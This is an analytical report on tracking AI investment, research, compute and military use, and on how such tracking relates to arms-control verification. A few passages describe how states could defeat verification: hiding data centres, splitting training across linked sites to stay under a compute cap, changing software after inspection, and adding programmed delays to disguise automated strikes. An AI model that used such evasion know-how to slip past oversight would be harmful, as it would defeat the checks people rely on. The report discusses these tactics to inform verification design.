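# Tracking AI investment, research and military use as groundwork for risk reduction and treaty verification

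## What AI tracking is and how it differs from verification

AI tracking is the continuous collection of data on who is developing artificial intelligence, what they spend on it, what hardware they run it on and who uses it. Government offices, intelligence agencies, think tanks and a few research groups count investment, scientific papers, specialised chips, data centres and defence contracts. They use any source they can get and do not ask the states or companies they watch for permission. In arms control, verification means gathering and assessing evidence on whether a party is keeping a specific rule it has agreed to. Trackers have no such rule to compare their data with, so they can report that a country doubled its stock of AI chips, but not that it broke an agreement by doing so.

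People confuse tracking with verification, partly because both can rely on the same satellites and spreadsheets, and partly because many who want better tracking want it to support a future agreement on military AI or on the most capable ("frontier") models. Whether tracking helps prepare for such an agreement is an open question, and the question is hard to follow without knowing what an AI system physically consists of.

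### What there is to count

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists of a file of numbers, called parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input, such as a question or a radar image, to compute an output. There are often billions of parameters. They start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training, developers feed the network an enormous number of examples, measure how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the outputs become useful. Running the finished model is called inference. The program computes an output from the user's input, and the parameters don't change.

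Nearly all of that arithmetic is multiplication and addition. One such operation on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and people measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a rate rather than a total but often has almost the same abbreviation. Confusing the two makes an estimate badly wrong. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and run models, which in practice means chips and the buildings and electricity that keep them running.

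Under a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, ten thousand chips can finish the training in about 17 days. Running the model takes only about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one chip can perform in half a second.

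That gap matters to anyone who hopes to control AI through hardware. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre conclude that training is the most effective point at which to restrict access through compute, because a trained model can spread by open release, leak or theft to people who could never have afforded to train it. They add that even imperfect chip controls could work, since a few smuggled chips are no use to someone who needs thousands. Running models now also takes a great deal of compute, because popular services answer millions of people a day and models that reason at length before answering have become common since the paper was written, but the argument still holds for a single user with a stolen copy.

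Counting chips does not show what they are used for. AI is dual-use: the same technology serves civilian and military purposes. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, written for the London institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) calls the term "dual-use" "somewhat ill-defined" and treats it as a spectrum. Commercial cloud services, on which armed forces also run their systems, are near the civilian end. Militaries adapt commercial language models for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. Even drone-targeting software, at the military end, could help an oil company monitor a remote installation. A tally of a country's data centres therefore measures what its armed forces could use, which may be very different from what they actually use.

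### One data centre, watched, notified and inspected

Tracking, verification and the confidence-building measures that fall between them differ in who consented, which rule the evidence bears on, and what happens after a bad finding.

Analysts are tracking AI when, for example, they use commercial satellite images to find and study a large data centre under construction in a rival country. They see long halls, cooling equipment and a new substation, estimate how much electricity the site will draw, use that to work out a range for the number of chips, and enter the range in a database. The owner has not consented and may not know. No rule caps the size of data centres, so the site cannot breach one. If the number is alarmingly high, the analysts can warn their own government, which can tighten its export controls or build a bigger site of its own but has no standing to demand an explanation.

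A confidence-building measure is a usually voluntary step that makes a state's conduct easier for a rival to understand without limiting the state's forces. For example, a state building a new site might tell its rival, before the site opens, where it is, roughly how big it is and what it is for. According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), the term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, notify one another of them and allow observers, all on a voluntary basis. The practice is older than the term, as Washington and Moscow had set up their crisis hotline in 1963.

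Here the builder has consented, but it can withdraw its consent. The rival can check whether the notification was honest, using its own means and at its own expense. If a later satellite image shows a third hall that the notification left out, the rival can ask about it and trust the next notification less, but it can do little else. Voluntary commitments are also easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement descended from Helsinki (War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, 2026). Still, as the same article fairly points out in defence of such measures, a departure from expected behaviour can serve as early warning.

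Finally, suppose the two states sign a treaty that bars each from installing more than 100,000 advanced chips at one site and requires each to declare every site with more than 5,000. (No such treaty exists and the numbers are invented.) Verification begins when inspectors with a right of entry count the chips and compare the result with the builder's declaration, its formal statement of what it holds. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes verification as an agreed process that runs from monitoring through technical analysis to a judgement on compliance. The paper was written with satellites and launch sites in mind, but its description fits a data centre reasonably well.

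With a treaty, states consent to verification by joining. Under one of the 16 verification principles the UN Disarmament Commission drew up in 1988, only the parties, or an organisation with their explicit consent, may verify compliance. If inspectors count 130,000 chips, the builder has broken a rule it accepted, and the rival can use whatever procedure the treaty provides, such as asking for clarification, consulting, or taking the evidence to other governments. The count does not settle the matter automatically, because states often reach the final judgement on political as well as technical grounds, as UNIDIR notes.

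Inspectors also need a baseline, the agreed or estimated starting inventory against which they measure later change. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the two sides first exchanged comprehensive data. Inspectors then checked the sites against that data, and the two sides updated it every six months. Without the first list, inspectors who found a missile in 1989 might not have known whether it was a violation or an existing missile that nobody had recorded.

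Real cases are less clear-cut than the farmland example. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Washington and Moscow relied on their own intelligence to check each other's compliance with the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear arsenals. This intelligence included the kind of photographs a tracker would use, but they counted as verification because there was an agreed limit to compare them with. Some confidence-building measures also allow for verification. Puscas describes verifiable measures in the Stockholm Document of 1986 and on-site inspections in the Vienna Document of 1990. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) proposes an intermediate approach called "demonstrative verification", in which a state tries, on its own initiative, to prove its compliance to an international audience, using a detailed protocol, open data and perhaps independent observers.

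AI diplomacy in late 2026 has not reached verification. The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents, but experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* said the two governments would still have to agree on what triggers a report. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in November to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Neither arrangement is publicly known to include a verification system.

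### The case for counting first

The diplomatic case for tracking rests on the claim that states cannot limit, insure against or verify what they cannot count, so measurement must start before negotiation. This "precondition claim" is similar to the case Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark made in 2021 for governments to monitor AI development, but it focuses on treaties. Its strongest version should be spelled out because the claim is easy to accept without examination and combines separate assertions about limiting, insuring and verifying.

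A limit has to specify what is counted and how many are allowed. If negotiators propose a ceiling of 100,000 chips without knowing whether the other side has 80,000 or 800,000, they do not know whether they are asking for no cut at all or a drastic one. Their own generals will also want to know this before anyone signs.

To price a risk, an insurer needs to know how many things could go wrong and how often they do. A government hedging against a rival's sudden advance has a similar problem when it decides how much spare capacity or defence to pay for. If its guess is wrong by a factor of ten, it wastes a lot of money or leaves the country exposed.

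Another of the 1988 principles requires a verification regime to cover all relevant weapons, facilities and activities, so inspectors need to know the total. They could count every chip at every declared site without error and still miss an undeclared site. They would most plausibly suspect that one exists if the declarations didn't match sales and production records, for example if the declarations added up to 300,000 chips and the records indicated 500,000. Inspectors can only make this comparison if someone has already compiled the records.

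Timing also matters, because chips change hands and records disappear, so a baseline gets harder to reconstruct every year. Armed forces also grow attached to what they use. Lamberth and Scharre observe that it may be easier to ban weapons that militaries have not yet built into their arsenals. This suggests that a state could miss its chance by waiting for perfect data, or may not notice the chance passing if it has no data. The 1988 principles call for attention to verification from the start of negotiations. UNIDIR goes further, holding that research on techniques can usefully begin before any obligation to verify exists.

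How much of this applies depends on the kind of agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes regimes that block access to a technology, bans on a weapon, limits on quantity, and rules about use in war. The precondition claim is most convincing for limits on quantity, where the parties agree on a number. It looks weaker for bans. The protocol on blinding lasers forbids weapons designed to cause permanent blindness and has worked so far without setting a quota. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections, though they require states to be open about destroying their stockpiles.

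Starting early also risks measuring the wrong thing. Under another principle from 1988, states can judge whether a verification method is adequate only in relation to a particular agreement. A team that has spent five years counting chips may find that the negotiators want to limit something else.

### Two doubts

One doubt is that the important part of AI leaves few external traces. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one of the same type. Inspectors may be able to see a vehicle's cameras and radar but not the algorithm that interprets their data. In the data centre on the farmland, an inspector could count every chip and not know whether the chips were training a translation model or a targeting model. If the difference between a permitted system and a forbidden one lies in software, the owner can also change that software after the inspectors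 leave, far faster than it could build a missile.

Lamberth and Scharre think states might get around this by limiting things an outsider can see, such as a drone's payload or how an uncrewed ship behaves near other ships, or by controlling compute. They also consider devices that continuously monitor military software, but warn that an army updating its software just before a conflict could set off an alert that other states read as a violation. Counting compute also has a weakness, because the same number of chips can support very different capabilities at different dates. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a reduction by a factor of about 4,000 over nine years.

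The other doubt is about how states will react to what tracking reveals. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see a trade-off in all arms monitoring because the openness that reassures a rival may also show it where to strike. Tracking adds a difficulty because the observed state has not agreed to it. A state that learns foreign analysts have found its data centre may hide the next one better. Bego warns that the growing dependence of armed forces and AI companies on each other could create distrust between countries. Accurate tracking of that dependence gives each side evidence for its suspicions.

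Tracking could also ease fears. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that much of the rhetoric about military AI may not match what armed forces actually invest, in which case accurate figures might calm people down. A defence ministry that feared a rival had 800,000 chips has less reason to race if it learns the number is 80,000. If it expected 80,000 and learns of 800,000, it will probably ask for a larger budget. In a separate text on arms control verification, UNIDIR says that the more trust there is, the less need there is for verification. This is a problem for anyone planning to gather data from rivals, because the states that most need to check on each other are the least willing to grant access.

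## Choosing what to measure

A government that wants to track AI can count chips, papers, patents, job advertisements, contracts and more, but no office has the staff to count all of them well. The fullest early plan for choosing among them is *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. It proposes that governments build permanent teams and tools for measuring AI, much as they already measure inflation. The paper is mostly about governing AI at home and mentions rival armies only in passing, so the plan needs adapting before it can support a treaty.

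### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark begin with cases where AI products took governments by surprise. Companies had released facial recognition, tools for faking video and biased language software into markets with few rules, and officials kept finding out late. To learn about a new technology, officials convened experts, which was slow and usually done only once. But these technologies had been in research for well over a decade, and AI researchers routinely publish papers, code and scores on standard tests, so a government that followed this material could have anticipated much of what happened.

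Whittlestone and Clark's plan covers AI systems already in use and capabilities still in the laboratory. Its main example of a system in use is facial recognition. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades showed that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and the American standards institute NIST later tested more than a hundred systems and found similar gaps. Both were occasional audits, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous testing because companies keep updating their products.

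Governments would track capabilities still in the laboratory by counting papers in each subfield, following test scores, and estimating from the papers how much compute and data each result took. The plan comes closest to military tracking in its security examples: software that recognises the same pedestrian on different cameras, identifies a speaker by voice, or attacks and defends other software autonomously. A jump in papers on cyberattack might persuade a government to spend more on cyberdefence. Governments could also use the data to check products against regulation, rank them for buyers, make impact assessments more rigorous, compare countries and direct research money.

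Governments would set the objectives and keep the core datasets and search tools, while universities and companies did some of the work under contract. The smallest version is extra money for teams that already do something similar, and the largest is a new department. Whittlestone and Clark worried that a government would set up a measurement body with no connection to anyone who makes decisions, so they tied each of eight pilot projects to an existing policy problem:

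- surveying AI datasets to see whom they leave out, and paying for data to fill the gaps;
- using publication data to find where a country's research is strong or falling behind;
- running competitions that reveal progress in, say, industrial robots;
- funding better tests in commercially important fields;
- following the use of AI for particular tasks at work, to prepare for changes in jobs;
- recording cases of harm across the country;
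- counting AI adoption or spending sector by sector;
- working out what share of talent, data and computing power each actor controls.

The last project matters most for arms control because only it would produce anything like a baseline. The competitions look less promising. Amazon ran one for warehouse robots from 2015 to 2017 and then stopped because, as Whittlestone and Clark understood it, the company was disappointed with the progress.

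They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of measurement to release harmful products, surprised officials would write laws in a hurry, and private money would pay for measurement that served commercial interests.

### What governments built and what others built

Two years later, Clark (2023), in *Information Markets and AI Development*, still thought that most governments' grasp of AI was declining, just as large-scale deployment began. Some parts of the plan now exist. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 (since renamed the AI Security Institute), which is close to the in-house technical team that Whittlestone and Clark wanted. In 2026, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published an AI index and a study of AI incidents reported in the media. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites both. Researchers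 are still working out how to sort such incidents, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which cites the 2021 proposal, is one attempt.

Governments have made less progress on computing power. President Biden ordered American developers in October 2023 to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* was still calling for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. Whittlestone and Clark had asked for less, and in a footnote they ruled out access to company information beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. That limit probably made the plan easier for companies to accept, but customer-level access would not show governments how many chips a company holds or how a rival's army uses AI.

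The division of labour also differs from the 2021 plan, in which governments choose the questions and hold the data, and outsiders supply expertise. Today outsiders often do all three. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, measured American government spending on AI using contracts from the repository of a private firm, Leadership Connect. Deltek, which sells market information to government contractors, searches the defence budget every year for programmes its clients might work on.

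This closely resembles the prediction about commercial measurement, although it doesn't imply bad faith. A contractor looking for business wants to know about every programme with some AI in it, so a negotiator who needs a total and uses the contractor's figure will get one that is much too large. Moving the work into government would not have solved this by itself, because the Pentagon has had trouble counting its own AI.

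### Four steps from a question to a number

The first step in choosing what to measure is to state the decision that the measurement will inform. A minister may naturally ask "Are we falling behind in military AI?", but this is a poor question to measure because no answer would show what to do. Suppose instead that a defence ministry must decide by March whether to buy more defences against a rival's AI-guided drones. That decision gives the analysts a deadline and some idea of the precision they need. If the ministry would buy the same defences against 2,000 drones as against 5,000, the analysts can stop refining their estimate once they know the rival's total is in that range.

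*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly organises its indicators around what decision-makers can observe and act on. It also warns against treating indicators as tripwires that set off an automatic response. The warning seems right for military data, because a government that promised to react at a certain count would also be reacting to errors in the count.

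The second step is to fix the definition and the unit. An "AI-guided drone" could mean one that steers itself to a target chosen by an operator, or one that chooses the target itself. The ministry could count drones ordered, delivered or issued to troops. The choice of unit alone can greatly change the result. Denford and colleagues found 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. The government had committed $7.2 billion under them, but their potential value was $91.8 billion, nearly 13 times as much. Both figures are correct, and a news report could use either.

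In the third step, the analysts list candidate indicators, which for the drones might include tenders, deliveries, factory extensions, operator training courses and wreckage. Writing this list before checking which data are easy to get helps them avoid fitting the question to the available data. In the fourth step, they score the candidates.

### What counts as "AI"

Most of the trouble comes in the second step. In March 2024 the Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) searched the research and procurement parts of that request by keyword and arrived at $20.9 billion, almost 12 times as much. Deltek counted the full cost of every programme that used AI, even in part, because the budget documents do not separate the AI from the rest. It warns that the total is not the AI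 budget.

The smaller figure is not much more reliable. DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024) reports that officials, when asked, could not immediately list the programmes the $1.8 billion covered. The Pentagon's comptroller, Mike McCord, told reporters that a detailed breakdown was hard to produce because AI was in "so many things", according to C4ISRNET (2024).

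An analyst who distrusts the level of a spending estimate can't simply rely on its trend instead. Deltek's total fell by $2.4 billion from 2023 to 2025, even though it counted more programmes. The fall came from a few large programmes, many of which seem to include other technologies, so the Pentagon may not have cut its AI spending.

Including robotics changes the total even more. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy" in fiscal 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Aerial drones accounted for $9.4 billion and vessels on and under the water for another $2.4 billion, leaving about $1.6 billion for everything else. The request looks like a sevenfold increase over the previous year's $1.8 billion, but much of the difference may be drones that the older label left out.

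American civilian research budgets show the same effect, though their categories are more clearly separated. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates government computing research, separates "Core AI", meaning projects mainly about AI, from an "AI Crosscut" of projects that involve AI but are mainly about something else. In the request that ExecutiveGov (2024) describes, the core came to $1.9 billion and the crosscut to $1.2 billion, so the total for AI research was either $1.9 billion or $3.1 billion, depending on whether the crosscut is counted. NITRD also has separate headings for robotics and large-scale data analysis, which a broader definition of AI could include.

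Research output is also hard to measure. Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020), in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, used three methods to identify AI research in the same collection of scientific articles from 2010 onwards. A keyword search found 1.08 million AI articles, a mix of keywords and machine learning found 1.42 million, and a language model trained on researchers' own subject labels found 1.73 million. Only 18.8 percent of the articles picked by any method were picked by all three. In their own analysis, China overtook the United States in highly cited AI papers in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI, which defined AI differently and used other ways of assigning papers to countries, had projected that this would happen in 2025. A minister who read only one of these studies would believe either that China was already ahead or that the United States would lead for several more years.

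Counts of AI patents vary even more. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of identifying AI patents among American patents granted from 1990 to 2019. The narrowest method found 67,187 and the widest found 595,047. Of the patents found by at least one method, only 1.36 percent were found by all four. Two of the methods showed growth speeding up in recent years, while the other two showed it slowing down.

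Part of the difficulty is that vendors sell some products as AI that their own engineers would call "classic statistical methods" (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). No single definition will fix this. Aspen Digital has collected influential definitions for lawmakers and gives reasons for choosing different ones in different contexts. Murdick and colleagues recommend publishing the method along with examples of what it includes and excludes, and Hötte and colleagues recommend using several methods. An analyst comparing two states should apply the same rule to both and report a narrow and a wide total. Treaty drafters would do better to avoid the word "AI" where they can and limit something with a physical unit, such as chips above a stated performance.

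### Scoring the candidates

Most bad indicators fail at least one of five criteria. Validity is how closely the indicator tracks what the decision depends on. Observability is how much an outsider can see without the owner's help. The cost of faking is how much the observed state would have to spend to make the number misleadingly high or low. Delay is the time between an event and its appearance in the data. Coverage is the share of the activity that the data could include.

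The grades below are rough judgements for one question, how much AI a rival's armed forces will be using in two years. A different question would change the grades, especially those for validity.

| Indicator | Validity | Observability | Cost of faking | Delay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Low: money may buy research, drones or office software | High for open budgets and listed companies | Low: a new label is enough | Months to over a year | Misses secret budgets |
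| Papers | Low: they show research strength | High | Low: a state can publish more, or stop | Months after the research, often years before use | Misses classified and much company work |
| Patents | Low | High once published | Medium: filing costs money and reveals the idea | Usually 18 months from filing | Misses trade secrets |
| Talent | Low to medium | Medium: job advertisements, author lists | Low: employers can change job titles | Months | Misses secret posts |
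| Compute | Medium: it limits what forces could run | Medium: large sites only | High for large sites | Months, while construction goes on | Misses rented and scattered chips |
| Contract notices | Medium to high: they show a commitment | High in some states, almost nil in others | Medium: vague wording is cheap, a real award is not | Weeks to months after award, often years before use | Misses classified purchases |
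| Fielded systems | High | Low: the software is out of sight | High for hardware, low for claims about software | Short, if anyone sees them | Patchy |

The most valid indicator for this question is also the hardest to observe. The usual remedy is to combine indicators that have different weaknesses, such as contract notices and sightings of equipment. Papers and patents are a poor combination because secrecy hides both.

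Even an observer with full access would face several of these gaps. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by GAO, the US congressional auditor, told the Pentagon to improve how it inventories its own AI. FEDweek reports that the department cannot say who counts as an AI worker. Delays can also be long, even in the most open systems. The White House sent its fiscal 2026 budget to Congress in May 2025, but NITRD (2026) published its account of the computing research in that budget a year later, when more than half of the fiscal year had passed.

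When direct evidence is unavailable, researchers look for indirect signs. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) ran an AI-text detector over public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. The detector flagged almost nothing in 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. This method is inexpensive and needs no one's permission, but it only shows that officials use language models to draft documents. A general staff could use AI to plan a war without any sign of it appearing in press releases.

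### A cap on training runs

A treaty might forbid any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, would reach that cap in about 96 days. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which requires a large building and a substantial electricity supply.

Outsiders can use satellites to detect the construction of data centres, chip factories and power infrastructure, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this method as highly feasible within a year. Infrared images can show that a site is running, because constant computing and cooling may keep its temperature in a narrow range all day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds another source of evidence, the public statements of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides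 chips.

Multiplying the estimated number of chips by time gives a ceiling on how much computation a site could have done. An analyst can say that the site could break the cap in about three months, but not that it has. Satellite images are unlikely to tell an AI data centre from any other kind, and nothing outside the building distinguishes one long training run from a year of answering customers' questions. The ceiling can still show that a site is too small to have broken the cap yet. A site with 2,000 chips would need four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors could leave it for later.

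That reassurance fails if a developer links 15 such sites and trains one model across all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers the growing success of decentralised training a problem for finding hidden clusters. The cap would also restrain developers less as algorithms improve. At the upper bound of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model that needs 30,000 chips for 96 days today would then need only 300 to 3,000 chips for the same period.

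### A human in the decision

A rule that a human must take part in every major military decision, like the one Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to in November 2026, is already hard to define. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US treasury secretary refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to launching a major operation, although an army makes thousands of military decisions for each major operation it launches.

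Even if the two sides settled all that, the evidence available to an outsider would not show whether an officer weighed the machine's recommendation or approved 200 targets in a row without reading them. Published doctrine describes what officers should do, tenders for command software might specify an approval button, and footage of an exercise might show officers at their screens. An analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations if nobody defines which decisions must stay with people. That reliance would not be visible from outside the command post.

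Speed is the only physical clue that a strike was fully automated. If a strike follows the first radar contact within two seconds, probably no one deliberated about that target. But a human may have authorised the whole engagement an hour earlier, which might satisfy the rule, and a state that wanted to hide full automation could easily program a delay of a few minutes. Speed can also be observed only once the shooting has started.

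Judged by the five criteria, every candidate measure is invalid, too easy to fake, or both. The evidence relevant to the rule is the record of who saw what, for how long, and what they changed before giving the order. The armed force that gave the order holds that record and has strong military reasons to keep it secret.

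## Measuring investment and defence budgets

Money is easier to track than command decisions. Investors announce deals, listed companies publish accounts, and in open states legislators vote on the defence budget in some detail. Analysts usually track private investment, public funding for civil research, and defence spending separately, because different people record them under different rules. The same dollar can still appear in two of these records, or twice in one.

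### How a deal database produces a total

Most figures for private AI investment come from commercial deal databases. The firms that run them collect press releases, company filings and news reports, and record the company, date, amount and investors for each deal. They then decide, by hand or with software, whether each company counts as an AI company. Adding up the amounts by year and country gives the national totals that newspapers print.

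These databases count either all of a company's funding or none of it. If a delivery firm qualifies as an AI company, its whole funding round enters the total, including the money for vans. A company that funds AI development from its own profits makes no deal for the databases to record, so they miss most of what Google or the Chinese internet company Tencent spends on its own models.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's HAI institute, uses data from the firm Quid to give two investment totals for 2025 that are easy to confuse. "Corporate investment" was $581.7 billion, which includes private financing, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. "Private investment" was $344.7 billion, which includes only financing such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies that have received more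 than $1.5 million since 2013. Excluding very small companies in this way affects a count of companies far more than a total in dollars.

The private total is more useful for tracking than the corporate total, which includes $214.4 billion of acquisitions. An acquisition mostly pays a company's previous owners, so it may not provide new money to spend on AI. Including acquisitions can also count the same money twice. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 and agreed in May to buy the device start-up IO for $6.5 billion. To the extent that OpenAI paid with its investors' money, a total that includes both deals is too high. The corporate total can also miss deals that achieve much of what an acquisition would but are not legally acquisitions. For example, Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its key staff.

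Stanford HAI gives these private figures for 2025:

| | Private AI investment | Of which generative AI | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | $163.6 billion | 1,953 |
| Europe | $20.9 billion | $3.2 billion | 639 |
| China | $12.4 billion | $1.5 billion | 161 |

In 2025 the United States attracted about 23 times as much private money as China, but the ratio depends heavily on the period. From 2013 to 2025 it was less than six, with totals of $757.3 billion and $131.8 billion. A few enormous deals also affect any single year's figures. OpenAI's $40 billion round equals 12 percent of the world total for 2025 and more than three times the Chinese total. Dating such a round by payment rather than announcement could move a substantial part of the American lead into another year.

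Quid recorded 5,505 private deals in 2025, 324 of them with no disclosed amount. The report's average deal size, $66.5 million, equals the total divided by the other 5,181 deals, so the total seems to count the undisclosed deals as zero. Those deals are probably small, and even at the average size they would add only about 6 percent. The error would be larger for a country where companies disclose less.

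The OECD has built its own series from venture capital deals recorded by another data firm, Preqin. It identifies AI companies using Preqin's categories and keywords in company descriptions. Since venture capital is only one kind of private financing, OECD and Stanford figures for the same country and year can differ without either being wrong. An analyst comparing the United States and China should take both figures from the same source.

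Very little of this money is visibly military. Stanford HAI assigns $5.3 billion of the 2025 total to defence and $1.4 billion to drones. Bego puts private investment in defence as a whole at more than $48 billion in 2025, about nine times Stanford HAI's figure for defence, but that total includes companies that do not work on AI. Neither defence figure includes investment in a general-purpose language model that an army later adapts.

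### What the cloud companies spend

Deal databases also miss most data centre construction, because the largest cloud companies pay for it out of revenue and borrowing. That spending appears in their accounts as capital expenditure, or capex, the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. According to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the four companies' plans after the first quarter were 77 percent above the $410 billion they spent in 2025. The planned 2026 total is more than twice what private investors put into AI companies worldwide in 2025.

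Some of this spending is not on AI. Amazon's capex includes warehouses, and a data centre may run online shops and email as well as AI models. The companies also build in many countries, so a capex total for American companies includes spending outside the United States. For example, Stanford HAI lists a Microsoft plan to spend $17.5 billion in India.

Capex and venture funding also overlap. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, mostly to rent cloud capacity, according to figures the research group Epoch AI compiled for the Stanford report. The developers pay partly with investors' money, and the cloud companies can use the payments to buy more chips.

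### How $10 billion becomes $22 billion

Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI developer. The developer pays $6 billion of it to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends that $6 billion on chips. A deal database records $10 billion of investment, the developer's accounts show $6 billion of spending on compute, and the cloud company reports $6 billion of capital expenditure. Adding these figures gives $22 billion, although investors put in only $10 billion. Including the chip maker's sales would bring the total to $28 billion.

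The remedy is to count the money at only one point in the chain. To measure how much money came in, an analyst counts the investors' $10 billion and ignores the rest. To measure what the money bought, an analyst counts the $6 billion of chips and then looks for the other $4 billion, which the developer may have spent on salaries or may still have in the bank.

Real cases are harder because companies borrow and invest in one another. If the cloud company had bought the chips with a $6 billion loan before the developer paid it anything, $16 billion of outside money would have entered, at least until the cloud company repaid the loan. If the chip maker had supplied $2 billion of the original $10 billion out of its earlier sales to the same cloud company, some of the investment would be money that had already passed between these companies. Outsiders often cannot find out who financed each step,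 and in that case it is better to list the totals separately than to add them.

### Public money for research

Governments publish more about their civil research than companies do about theirs, but they rarely publish a figure for AI alone. One way to estimate it is to count programme by programme, asking each agency which of its programmes are about AI and how much they cost, as the American coordinating office NITRD does. Another is keyword counting, which means searching the descriptions of grants and contracts for AI terms and adding up the value of those that match.

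A health agency might run a $50 million programme on cancer imaging in which one team spends $5 million on software that recognises tumours. Officials counting by programme would report $5 million if they split the budget and $50 million if they did not. A keyword search for "artificial intelligence" would count all $50 million if the phrase appeared in the programme's description, and nothing if the description mentioned only "image recognition". A programme count depends on the judgement of officials, who may want their work to look fashionable. A keyword count is easier for others to repeat, but it can change because vocabulary has changed, even if spending has not.

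Stanford HAI estimates that American public investment in AI-related contracts and grants totalled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Its European figure for the same years is about $3.7 billion, of which Britain accounts for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. The more than fivefold gap is partly due to the American figure including grants, a common way of funding university research, while the European figure covers only contracts. Much of the European spending is recent, with Britain committing 28 percent of its 12-year total in 2024 alone and Germany about 40 percent.

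When a government publishes only part of its spending, analysts have to extrapolate. Suppose ten provinces that account for 40 percent of all provincial research spending publish their AI grants, which total 8 billion yuan. Scaling up gives 20 billion yuan for the country, provided that the other provinces spend the same share of their research budgets on AI. They may well spend less, since a province with a large AI programme has more reason to publicise it. If they spent half that share, the total would be 14 billion, so an honest estimate would give a range of 14 to 20 billion yuan.

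### Chinese state funding

China is the most important case for extrapolation and one of the hardest. Much of the state's money reaches companies through government guidance funds, which officials set up both to earn a return and to support the government's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies.

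The $184 billion can't reliably be added to the private total. The two figures cover different periods (the private series runs from 2013 to 2025), and some of the money may be in both. When a guidance fund and a private investor join the same financing round, a deal database may record the whole round as private investment. A guidance fund also buys shares, which it may later sell at a profit, so its money is not equivalent to an American research grant, which is not repaid. Adding the two figures would give China about $316 billion and shrink the American lead in cumulative investment from nearly six times to 2.4 times.

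The announced size of a fund is an even less reliable measure than figures for money already spent. In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. Readers cannot tell from that figure how much will go to AI or how much will be spent each year, and a fund's announced size may be a target it never reaches.

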